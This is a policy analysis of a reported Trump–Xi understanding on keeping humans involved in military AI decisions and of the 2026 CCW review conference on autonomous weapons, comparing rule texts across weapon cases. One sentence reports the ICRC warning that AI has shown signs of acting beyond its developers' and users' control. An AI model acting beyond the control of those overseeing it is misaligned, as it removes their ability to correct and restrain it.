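Trump and Xi then met Vladimir Putin, and the three governments released a joint text, which appears in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

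The declaration does not mention AI. Its nuclear paragraph would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima commitment, and repeating it there would have extended it to Russia, which took no part in the Lima statement. It is not publicly known whether anyone proposed this.

The nuclear promise also has little substance. Reuters reported that the leaders set no timetable for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks, which Trump has long wanted and China has consistently refused, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Putin told reporters afterwards that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Still, the three governments published a common text within hours of meeting, so Trump and Xi could have had a written sentence on military AI if they had wanted one.

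### What Bessent said on 20 November

Ordoñez (2026) reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* that Trump took no formal questions from reporters before leaving China. Trump held a news conference in Washington the next day. The account of a rule on military AI came from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC that Friday after returning from Shenzhen.

According to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip. He also mentioned other safeguards, which the report did not specify.

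| | Xinhua on Xi, 19 November | Trump, 19 November | Bessent, 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI in general | AI in general | Military decisions and actions |
| Human role | AI always stays under human control | Not specified | Humans are always involved, and AI is not autonomous in major actions |
| Status | Something the two countries should do | Agreed | Agreed |

Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. On the Monday of that week, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said the best defence against cyberattacks using them was for American companies to keep their lead.

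Bessent might have been referring to a written text. He said competition was irrelevant "when it says that both sides agree" to keep a human involved in launching any major operation. "It says" would normally refer to a document, but people often talk loosely on television, and no such document has come to light.

### Do "any" and "major" conflict?

On a strict reading, Bessent's wording is redundant. If a human had to approve every military decision that AI makes, AI could never act autonomously, and singling out major actions would add nothing.

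The two halves are consistent if a person can be "involved" without approving each action. The crew of a Phalanx, for example, is involved because it switches the gun on and can turn it off, but it does not approve each shot. A person would have to make the decision to take a major action, such as bombing another country's airfields. On this reading, some human involvement is always necessary, and autonomy is unacceptable only in major actions.

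Alternatively, Bessent may have meant only major actions all along and said "any" for emphasis. When he repeated the agreement later in the interview, he mentioned only the launch of major operations. That version is much narrower, because it would not apply to a border patrol's drone that fired on a boat, or to the choice of individual targets once a large operation was under way.

Reuters paraphrased Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in military decisions that "use" AI, but he spoke of decisions that AI "makes". If an officer orders a strike after reading a program's recommendations, the decision uses AI, but the officer makes it. Reuters' wording covers this case, though it adds no requirement because a human is already involved. Bessent's own wording may not cover it.

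Part of a treaty drafter's job is to settle this kind of question. The Geneva experts debated for months whether an autonomous weapon must "identify" a target as well as select it. A sentence spoken in an interview is too imprecise for such close analysis, and without a text there is no way to tell which meaning the two leaders had in mind, or whether they had the same one.

### Who is bound

Bessent's statement does not itself commit either country. Under the customary law of treaties, presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can speak for their states without showing special authority, but finance ministers have no such general power. If a commitment exists, Trump and Xi made it at their meeting, and Bessent's statement is a witness's account of it.

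Bessent gives only the American account. Xi's published words do not contain the promise that Bessent described, and China may not accept his wording. Of the earlier American announcements, China confirmed the AI incident channel in September but not the claims about Iran and North Korea in May. Xinhua did not mention military use, but this does not show that Bessent was wrong, because official accounts of such meetings leave out much of what leaders discuss. Human control also fits China's stated policy, so Xi had little reason to refuse. The fairest conclusion is that Xi probably said something that Bessent could honestly summarise as he did, and that China has left itself free to describe it differently.

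An understanding between Trump and Xi could still have practical effects, because each commands his country's armed forces. Trump could order the Pentagon to write the rule into Directive 3000.09, which does not currently require a person to approve each attack. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which controls the Chinese military, and could issue a similar order. Neither order would need a vote. Until the two leaders issue them, officers on both sides have only their existing rules to follow, and Bessent mentioned no new instructions.

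The Lima commitment is stronger in one respect, because both governments published it. It is not legally binding either, and neither Xinhua's account of the bilateral meeting nor the three-way declaration repeats it. Bessent's version is consistent with Lima, since a nuclear launch would surely count as a "major military action", but he is not reported to have mentioned nuclear weapons.

### Why the Treasury secretary announced it

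Bessent had worked on AI with China for months, though a promise about military decisions would more naturally come from the Pentagon. Axios, as cited by Stan, reported that Bessent concentrated on setting up the incident channel in talks with Chinese officials before the September summit. His interest seems to have come from finance. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May that he had warned of large-scale AI attacks on American banks and urged the financial sector to prepare.

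He was also one of the officials whose interviews had served in place of a readout in Beijing. So there is a mundane explanation for his announcement. He had been in Shenzhen, knew the subject, and was on television the next day to talk about trade and chips.

Bessent has no authority over American forces, and his remarks do not show that the Pentagon helped to draft the rule or has worked out how to apply it. On the Chinese side, Xinhua named four officials who attended, including the foreign minister, Wang Yi, and He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles economic talks with Washington. Its list was incomplete but did not include a defence minister. The leaders may have consulted their generals beforehand, but the published evidence suggests a conversation among politicians, diplomats and economic officials.

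### After the meeting

The White House issued fact sheets in May and September, but none on the Shenzhen meeting has been found. Udinmwen reported that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

The action plan that Xinhua mentioned is the most obvious place to put the understanding on military AI in writing. Both sides agreed to prepare the plan, and Xi told Trump that the key to good relations was acting on what the leaders had already agreed. If the plan included a sentence on military AI, China would be publicly committed to it for the first time since Lima. Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Miami in mid-December, would be an early opportunity, though Reuters expected it to deal with tariff cuts and the trade truce.

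## 16 to 21 November 2026: the Geneva review conference

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on Thursday 19 November, the parties to the CCW were on the fourth day of their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva and still had no agreed agenda. They had until Friday to decide what the Group of Governmental Experts should do with the elements it had adopted in September. A clear majority wanted the experts to negotiate a treaty. Early on Saturday, the parties agreed only that the experts would draft "an instrument" by 2028, and left open whether it would be legally binding.

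### The competing proposals

The United States submitted its plan in a working paper dated 4 November. It proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the working papers and the final document. American officials argued that governments could apply such a document without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice changed. They also said that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

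Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted nearly the opposite. In a paper of 13 November, they asked for a mandate to negotiate a new protocol and present a draft within a year. They argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disputes instead of experts repeating the same discussions. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also called for urgent work on a binding instrument.

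A third proposal, circulated among the conference documents, gave negotiators two years to draft a protocol. This became the main text under discussion.

| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five others | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
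| Two-year proposal | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument whose legal nature is undecided | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The parties took the deadline from the two-year proposal and the number of meeting days from the American one, so the experts have 20 days of formal meetings before they report. That is fewer than under any of the three proposals, and fewer than the 30 days they had needed to agree on the elements alone.

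The American argument about speed has some force, but the American timetable weakens it. The CCW's parties adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in October 1995, but it did not take effect until July 1998. By May 2026 it had 111 parties, 17 fewer than the convention itself. If the seven states had obtained a draft protocol in November 2027 and ratification had taken as long as for lasers, the protocol would have been in force by about August 2030, only eight months after the date by which Washington wanted a first version of its non-binding document.

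A short deadline would not have removed the main obstacle, though, because negotiators in the CCW also decide by consensus. The governments that opposed a protocol in November 2026 could have blocked the finished draft a year later. The seven states were in effect betting that a government would find it harder to reject a complete text with broad support than to refuse to start negotiations.

### Russia's dispute over observers

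Russia had warned the experts in September that it might reopen the rules if campaign groups politicised their work. In November it carried out a similar threat, mainly against the European Union. The EU has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war in Ukraine.

Trouble began the week before the conference, when two annual meetings on existing CCW protocols, one on explosive remnants of war and the other on mines and booby traps, closed without adopting an agenda. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Russia would accept the agenda and the rules only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any state complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole slot would have to end.

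Under that arrangement, one complaint about an EU statement on Ukraine could also have silenced the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots for the day. Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU's Council, called it "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany objected that a single delegation would take over powers that belong to the conference president. Britain thought that moving observers to the end of the day implied they had nothing to add. The United States also objected, siding on this question with many supporters of a treaty.

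CCW meetings had been fragile for some time. The parties skipped the general debate at their 2025 annual meeting, which lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The meeting's president, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda, had accepted the nomination on the understanding that it would be short.

The review conference opened on Monday 16 November with the dispute unresolved. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the dispute disrupted the first day. Russia blocked the agenda, and the talks moved off camera. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, as a review conference ordinarily does, and they dropped the opening part of their final declaration because they could not agree on it.

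Many international bodies can settle a procedural dispute by majority vote, but the CCW habitually requires consensus even on its agenda. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus there "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". A government that dislikes a proposal can therefore use up the time for discussing it without openly opposing it. Russia's complaint about the EU was probably sincere, since it predates this conference, but the delay also suited Russia because it wanted no negotiations.

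### How many states wanted a treaty

Delegations stated their positions despite the procedural dispute. By midweek, campaigners had counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they made up about three-quarters of its members. About a dozen states also backed the one-year deadline.

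The campaign's worldwide figure is higher. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the campaign lists 130 countries as supporters of a binding instrument, and that its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said only about a dozen opposed one, naming the United States, Israel and Russia. These are an advocacy group's counts, and a state that is "open to" a protocol has promised less than one that demands it. Still, other accounts describe broad support. *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that nearly 100 countries had backed binding negotiations, and the ICRC called the majority in favour overwhelming.

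Press reports differ on whether Britain, France and Germany supported a protocol. Britain and Germany objected to the Russian conditions, but that does not show that they supported a protocol, because the United States made similar objections while opposing a treaty.

In 2024 Japan's government told the UN that it preferred effective rules to legally binding provisions and wanted the work on autonomous weapons to stay in the CCW, where the countries with the most advanced technology take part. It is not publicly known whether Japan still held this position in November 2026.

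### How the United States used the Trump–Xi talks

The Guardian reported that the American delegation cited the talks between Trump and Xi on human control while resisting a binding treaty. No transcript of these remarks has come to light, so it is uncertain whether the delegation presented the talks as a finished agreement, as Bessent did, or only as a sign that the two governments were discussing the subject.

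Washington had submitted its case for a non-binding document fifteen days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, so its position did not depend on their meeting. The talks gave its diplomats an extra argument, that major powers can deal with the problem directly. This argument is consistent with the policy they had stated at the UN a year earlier.

It has a weakness as an argument against a treaty, because if both leaders accept that humans must stay involved in military decisions, they would give up little by agreeing to a protocol with the same requirement. The delegation could reply that a treaty would be harder to change and might contain other restrictions. But that is a reason to negotiate a narrow protocol, and the United States did not want to negotiate any protocol.

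### China's position

China apparently did not regard its talks with Trump as a substitute for a treaty. The Guardian reported that China voiced support in Geneva for a protocol, or at least willingness to accept one. Three weeks earlier, China had abstained in the General Assembly's First Committee on a resolution that urged the CCW's parties to move on to negotiations.

The two positions are compatible if China objects mainly to the forum, as its earlier statements suggest. China has a veto in the CCW, so it could keep anything it rejected out of a protocol negotiated in Geneva.

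China also risked little by sounding favourable to binding rules, because it knew that the United States and Russia opposed them. It could present itself as more cooperative than Washington without much chance of having to negotiate. Even if negotiations had begun, China could have proposed its own narrow definition of the weapons to ban.

The known facts about the final night do not show how much China wanted a protocol. The most detailed account names Russia and the United States as having weakened the text and does not mention China. If China had seriously wanted negotiations, it might have pressed Russia, its closest major partner, to allow them. There is no public evidence that it did so or refused to.

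### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Magnus Løvold was not neutral, since he works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for stronger international law. He also relied partly on what diplomats told him about closed meetings. But he quotes the successive drafts closely, and his account fits the adopted text.

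By Thursday evening, delegations had put square brackets around all the operative parts of the two-year proposal to show that not everyone had accepted the wording. From then on, the supporters of a treaty made one concession after another.

| Time | What the experts would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
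| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

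The "framework protocol" lasted only a few hours. Hardly anyone seemed to know what the term meant, since the CCW is already a framework convention to which states add protocols.

By 2 a.m. the supporters had given up on any promise that the result would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30 a.m. Diplomats said the head of the Russian delegation had insisted he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

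That may have been true, and it was also useful, because a negotiator who credibly says that his government will not let him compromise leaves the others to make the concessions. The other delegations could not check the claim in the middle of the night. They also had a reason to accept a weak text, because the experts' mandate ended with this conference. If the parties had agreed on nothing, the CCW would have had no body working on autonomous weapons in 2027.

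The public evidence for Russia's role on the last night is better than the evidence for America's. On Friday afternoon, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) also identified Russia as the main obstacle, and Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributed the failure to Russia. The final document does not name the governments that objected. The United States clearly opposed a binding protocol, but it is not known whether it would have accepted the 2 a.m. text if Russia had, because Russia's refusal meant it did not have to choose.

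### Does the verb matter?

"Elaborate" is a common word in UN mandates and does not rule out a treaty. The General Assembly used it when it set up the committees that wrote the UN conventions on organised crime and cybercrime, but it told those committees to elaborate a convention. The Geneva mandate is only for an "instrument", which could be a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines.

The CCW's history suggests that neither word decides the outcome. In 2002 its parties told experts to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, without specifying a protocol, and a year later they adopted a binding one. In 2007 they told experts to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions, but the effort collapsed in 2011, after other governments had concluded their own treaty.

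Russia probably saw "negotiate" as the greater commitment. A government that agrees to negotiate accepts that there is something to bargain over, and critics can accuse it of bad faith if it then refuses every text. If it agrees only to "elaborate", it can take part in drafting and still say that existing law is enough.

The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more, because the phrase would have required the experts to consider which autonomous weapons to ban and which to limit. Instead, they could fulfil the mandate with a guide to legal reviews, testing and training, much like the document Washington wanted.

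### What the parties adopted

The final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, formally endorses the September elements and gives the Group of Governmental Experts two years to draft an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The instrument should specify the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to lethal autonomous weapon systems, and how states can carry them out.

The experts are to examine how existing law applies, which measures would help states follow it, and whether it needs to be codified or developed further. Their report must make a recommendation on the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

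The new mandate requires the experts to write the instrument itself instead of a list of its possible contents. In 2023 the parties had told the group only to "further consider and formulate" elements, according to Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Treaty supporters at least avoided the alternative wording that delegations proposed on Thursday, "consider and formulate", which would have repeated the old verbs.

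As in 2023, the group must work by consensus, and the legal status of any text it produces is left open. A single government can therefore prevent it from recommending a protocol in 2028. Even if the group recommends one, any party could block it at the parties' meeting that year. The experts might also agree on a text but not on its legal status, much as they agreed on the elements in September without recommending negotiations.

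The first two sessions will run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. The chair will report on progress to the parties' meeting of 10 to 12 November 2027. The conference estimated that ten days of meetings would cost $348,700, and it added one permanent post to the small office that supports the convention.

The experts will start out disagreeing about substance as well as form. In its working paper for the conference, the ICRC pointed out that a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict was left out of the final elements despite wide support. It wants negotiators to add both that ban and the ban on weapons that target people. The new mandate allows the experts to discuss both bans but does not oblige them to include either.

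### Achievement or missed opportunity?

The conference president, the Swiss disarmament ambassador Julien Thöni, emphasised that the 128 states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument. ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, whose term ends in December, had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026.

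Negotiators also defended the result as better than nothing. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that they saw it as evidence that UN disarmament talks could still function. That mattered after a week in which the parties could not adopt an agenda, but it is a low standard, because a forum can keep functioning for years without restricting any weapon.

The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, but thought the number of states in favour of negotiations was a strong signal. It also warned that AI had shown signs of acting beyond the control of its developers and users. Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing", and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the risks of AI, called it an "empty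 agreement".

The experts have a more demanding task than before, and for the first time they must make a recommendation on legal form, so "empty" is too strong. But the parties have only postponed the question of whether to make new law, which has divided them since at least 2018, and have given the experts 20 days to work on it. The criticism is most convincing on the veto, because the mandate gives neither the United States nor Russia a new reason to accept in 2028 what they refused in 2026.

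Some critics therefore want to move the work outside the CCW. Before the conference Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process modelled on the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. Løvold drew the same conclusion afterwards. States that take this route could ban weapons without Russia's consent. If they start before the experts report in 2028, governments that prefer the CCW can argue that the experts deserve a chance to finish, but waiting would give armed forces two more years to buy the weapons that a treaty would ban.

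## What the Shenzhen understanding would restrict, and whether it helps or hinders wider rules

According to Bessent, the understanding is that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This is less strict than it sounds when applied to particular weapons. It can be compared with three more detailed texts: the five characteristics in China's 2022 working paper, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and the elements that the Geneva experts adopted in September 2026.

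### Four texts and five cases

In the nuclear case, software orders a launch and no person decides. In the drone case, an operator picks a truck, a jammer cuts the radio link, and the drone flies on and hits the truck. In the third case, an officer releases thirty loitering munitions to look for armoured vehicles in a ten-kilometre square for an hour. These small aircraft circle until they find a target and then dive into it. In the fourth, a program lists targets and officers approve each one. In the fifth, a Phalanx or similar gun operates in automatic mode.

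Only the directive is binding today, and it applies only to the Pentagon. The table shows what would happen if a government followed each text. The limits listed for the elements come from the December 2025 draft.

| Case | Bessent's formula | China's five characteristics | Directive 3000.09 | September 2026 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software orders a nuclear launch | Forbidden | Not banned | No specific rule, but separate US policy requires a human decision | Outside the CCW |
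| Drone loses its link and hits the target its operator chose | Allowed | Not banned, but not clearly "acceptable" | Allowed without senior review | Probably outside the definition |
| Loitering munitions search an area for vehicles | **Too vague** | Not banned; **too vague** on what rules apply | Allowed after two senior reviews | Allowed within limits; **too vague** on how tight |
| Officers approve an AI-made target list | Allowed, however fast they approve | Does not apply | Allowed without senior review | Does not apply |
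| Ship's automatic missile defence | **Too vague**, probably allowed | Not banned | Exempt from senior review if supervised | Allowed within limits |

Bessent's formula clearly forbids only software from starting a nuclear attack by itself, which Biden and Xi had already addressed in Lima. Less clearly, it would also forbid software from starting a large conventional attack by itself, and none of the other texts has a rule aimed at that. But no government is known to want software that can start a war.

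### Why some of the answers are hard

**Nuclear launch.** A ballistic missile launched by software would be lethal, autonomous and impossible to recall, and it might count as indiscriminate. But if the software did not learn and extend its own abilities, the missile would lack the fifth characteristic on China's list and escape the ban. China wrote the list for talks on conventional weapons, so this gap is not a sign that it wants automated launches. The Geneva elements have the same gap.

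When CNAS (2022) looked at the subject, both countries still required a human decision in nuclear command, so the nuclear rule would not have required either to change its practice. Bessent's formula would allow a president to make that decision based on a warning that came only from software.

Most of the texts allow an attack by a drone that has lost its link, because the operator made the decision that matters. China's paper does not, because it treats a weapon as acceptable only if people can suspend it at any time, and nobody can suspend this drone after the link fails.

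The case becomes much harder if the truck drives behind a building and the drone attacks a similar truck that comes out on the other side. If the software treated the second truck as a new target, it selected a target that no person had chosen, and the drone would be acting as an autonomous weapon under the directive. If it mistook one truck for the other, the drone's category under the directive would not change, although the attack would kill the wrong people in either case. Bessent's formula does not distinguish between these possibilities, because a human was involved in the attack from the start and an attack on one truck would hardly count as a major military action.

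**Loitering munitions.** The officer chose the area, the time and the type of vehicle, but the munitions choose the individual vehicles. Whether the officer is "involved" in each of those choices is unclear, because nobody has published a definition of the term. It is also unclear what counts as "major". One munition destroying one vehicle is a minor action. Thirty might destroy a company's armour, which could be major, but a person launched them. Under Bessent's narrower version, which covers only the launch of a major operation, the officer's order is enough, and the munitions can then choose the vehicles without further human involvement.

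Whether the munitions use AI also matters, because Bessent spoke only of "SI". A munition that homes in on radar signals may need only a fixed library of signals. A government could therefore comply by using simpler software, which might be worse at telling a tank from a tractor.

The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature is easier to apply. The munitions could target tanks but not pickup trucks, even those the enemy was using.

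Neither the US nor the Chinese navy would give up automatic defence against missiles, so any workable rule has to allow it. CNAS noted that shipboard defences, unlike nuclear command, do not require a human decision, and that they might be involved in a naval confrontation between the two countries. If a ship's automatic gun shot down a Chinese patrol aircraft after misidentifying it as a missile, it might kill only a few people but start a war. The action would be minor if judged by its size but major if judged by its consequences. Officers need to know in advance which measure applies, because they cannot work it out in the seconds before the gun fires.

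### Approving a target every 72 seconds

Bessent's formula would change least in the target-list case, because officers already approve each target. How effective their approval is as a safeguard depends on how much time they have to review each target.

At a hypothetical headquarters, 20 officers have to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Each officer has to make 50, which leaves 72 seconds per decision if no one takes a break.

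In 72 seconds an officer can read a short summary, look at an image or two and check a list of protected sites. That is rarely enough time to find out whether a family has moved into the building since the satellite passed over, or why the program identified the building as a weapons store. If a proper check took ten minutes, the headquarters would need 167 officers. With 20, it could spend ten minutes on each of the 100 most doubtful targets, but the other 900 would get about 13 seconds each. The officers would probably rely on the program to identify the doubtful targets.

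Research on automation bias suggests that time is only part of the problem. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from an AI system or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. This is a good reason for thorough training, since a short course may leave people too reliant on AI. But the participants were members of the public doing an exercise, so the results may not carry over to officers in a war.

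More accurate software also makes the remaining errors harder to catch, because people are bad at finding rare things. If 99% of the listed targets were correct, the 20 officers together would face ten wrong ones an hour, and each officer would see one about every two hours. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searching images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. At that rate, the officers would approve three wrong targets an hour. Checking a target is usually harder than spotting a tool in a picture, so the true figure could be higher. A 99% accurate list is still much safer for civilians than a 90% accurate one, but the improvement comes from the software, not from the officers' checks.

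In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said that during the war in Gaza they had spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by an AI system called Lavender, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined targets independently. If the officers' account is right, a human was involved in each decision.

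Fast approval can catch an obvious blunder, such as a hospital on the target list, and it leaves a named person responsible. An officer who sees several bad targets in a row can also stop the whole process. Fast approval is much less likely to catch a plausible mistake, such as a building that stored weapons last week but no longer does.

Both countries have reason to worry about the speed of combat. According to CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans about "hyperwar", both terms for the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to control. A commentary in China-US Focus warned that a high-speed battlefield could overwhelm commanders or "seduce" them into escalating an isolated incident. But an army that spent ten minutes on each target would fear losing to one that spent 13 seconds. A rule requiring only that a human be involved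 would not remove that fear, because both armies would be complying with it.

### How could anyone check?

If the two governments agreed to a clear written rule that a person must approve each target before a drone attacks it, each would want to know whether the other was obeying. In nuclear arms control, inspectors have been able to count missiles and bombers, which are large and take years to build. Human involvement depends on how people use a weapon at a particular moment, so inspectors would have nothing comparable to count.

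An inspector who opened up a drone could find the same camera, processor and radio whether or not the drone waits for human approval before attacking. The difference may be one software setting, which a technician could change as soon as the inspector had left. Hardware can rule some things out. For example, nobody can approve a target after launch if the drone has no radio receiver. But the presence of a receiver does not show that anyone is there to approve targets.

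Watching drones in combat does not settle the question either. When a drone loses its link and hits a truck, observers on the ground cannot tell whether the operator or the drone chose the target.

Records would be better evidence. For each attack, a useful record would show who approved it and when, what was on the screen, how long the person looked at it and which version of the software was running. No armed force would give a rival all of that, because the records would reveal how it finds targets. Each side could instead give the other only a cryptographic hash of each record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. If an attack later caused a crisis, the government holding the record could release that one alone, and the other government could check it against the code it already had.

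This would show that nobody had changed the record afterwards, but not that it was true when it was made. A program could generate approvals in the name of an officer who was asleep. A state that left an attack out of its records would be caught only if the other side knew about the attack and asked. Even an accurate record that an officer clicked to approve a target after 72 seconds does not show that the officer thought about it. Records are better evidence that an officer did not judge each target, for example when the officer approved 40 in a minute.

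Armed forces could also test the officers by slipping known mistakes into the target list and counting how many the officers reject. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to luggage X-rays. A defence ministry could do this without telling anyone and would learn more about human control than a foreign inspector could, but it would be reluctant to publish a bad result.

Nothing like this exists between Washington and Beijing. Two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan (2026) pointed out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the planned AI dialogue and incident channel had no means of verification or enforcement. She preferred to judge them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. A year earlier, an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025)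 had urged Trump and Xi to have their governments work out how to implement and verify human control of nuclear weapons. That rule would be the easiest to define, since it concerns one decision, but perhaps the hardest to inspect, because neither government would want the other to study how its leader orders a launch.

A promise can be useful even if nobody can verify it. Governments sometimes keep such promises because they agree with them, as they probably do on nuclear launch. But the 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

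### The case that it helps

No detailed independent assessment of the understanding has been found, so the arguments come mainly from officials and from people writing about the talks around it. Its chief advocate, Bessent, argued on 20 November that keeping a human involved in major operations had "nothing to do with competition". Two countries can compete to build the best AI and still agree not to use it in a particular way, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct some nuclear tests.

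In a speech in New York on 10 November, before he went to Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was speaking about AI in general, not weapons, but the speech makes it less likely that he improvised the whole idea on television ten days later.

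A shared principle could be useful because the two governments have little shared vocabulary. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts had not produced an agreed glossary of AI terms. The Chinese participants had begun to explain what they meant by "meaningful human control", but the Americans did not use the phrase. If officials had to explain "involved" and "major" to each other, they would at least find out where they disagreed.

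If a Chinese naval drone rammed an American ship, the incident channel would give Washington an occasion to ask whether a person had ordered it, and Washington could cite the understanding as a reason for Beijing to answer. Lonergan reported that when Bessent proposed the mechanism in September, he described its purpose as moving "from opaque to more transparency". But the channel may not cover military incidents. Even if it does, a government whose weapon had malfunctioned might claim that the act was deliberate, or say nothing, if the truth would reveal a weakness.

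The understanding could also influence the drafting in Geneva, which resumes in March 2027. An early draft of the elements from November 2024 would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch. If Trump and Xi meant what Bessent described, their diplomats could propose a similar ban for at least the largest attacks. The United States and China can each veto a text in the CCW, so wording that both accepted would remove two of the biggest obstacles, though Russia would remain one.

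The experts would still have to define the human role, which they have found difficult. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes them debating the meaning of their own phrase in September 2025. If American and Chinese diplomats brought Bessent's weaker word, "involved", to Geneva as the most their leaders would accept, that could lower the standard.

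### The case that it is empty, or gets in the way

The simplest objection is that the understanding contains nothing to implement. It has no text and no definition of "major", so a general cannot know which orders to change, and either government would find it hard to accuse the other of breaking its word.

For the first few weeks, a defender could fairly reply that leaders normally agree on a principle and leave the details to officials. But Lima is not an encouraging precedent, because it had little visible follow-up. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, according to Stanciuc. Nothing Bessent said would stop the new command from using any weapon in the table, as long as a person gave the order to start.

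The more serious criticism is that the understanding gives Washington a reason to resist a treaty, and the American delegation in Geneva reportedly cited the leaders' talks while opposing one. But the understanding cannot explain much of what happened in Geneva that week. Washington had stated its opposition before the leaders met. Stanciuc reported that two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. None of these governments took part in the talks between Trump and Xi, and Russia would have blocked a treaty mandate anyway.

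Any harm to wider rules is more likely to come later. When the experts report in 2028, the United States could argue that the two leading AI powers already have an arrangement and that a protocol might disturb it. That argument would probably persuade few delegations if the understanding were still one sentence from a television interview. It would be stronger if the understanding had become a written text with real restrictions, but then the treaty's supporters would have less to complain about.

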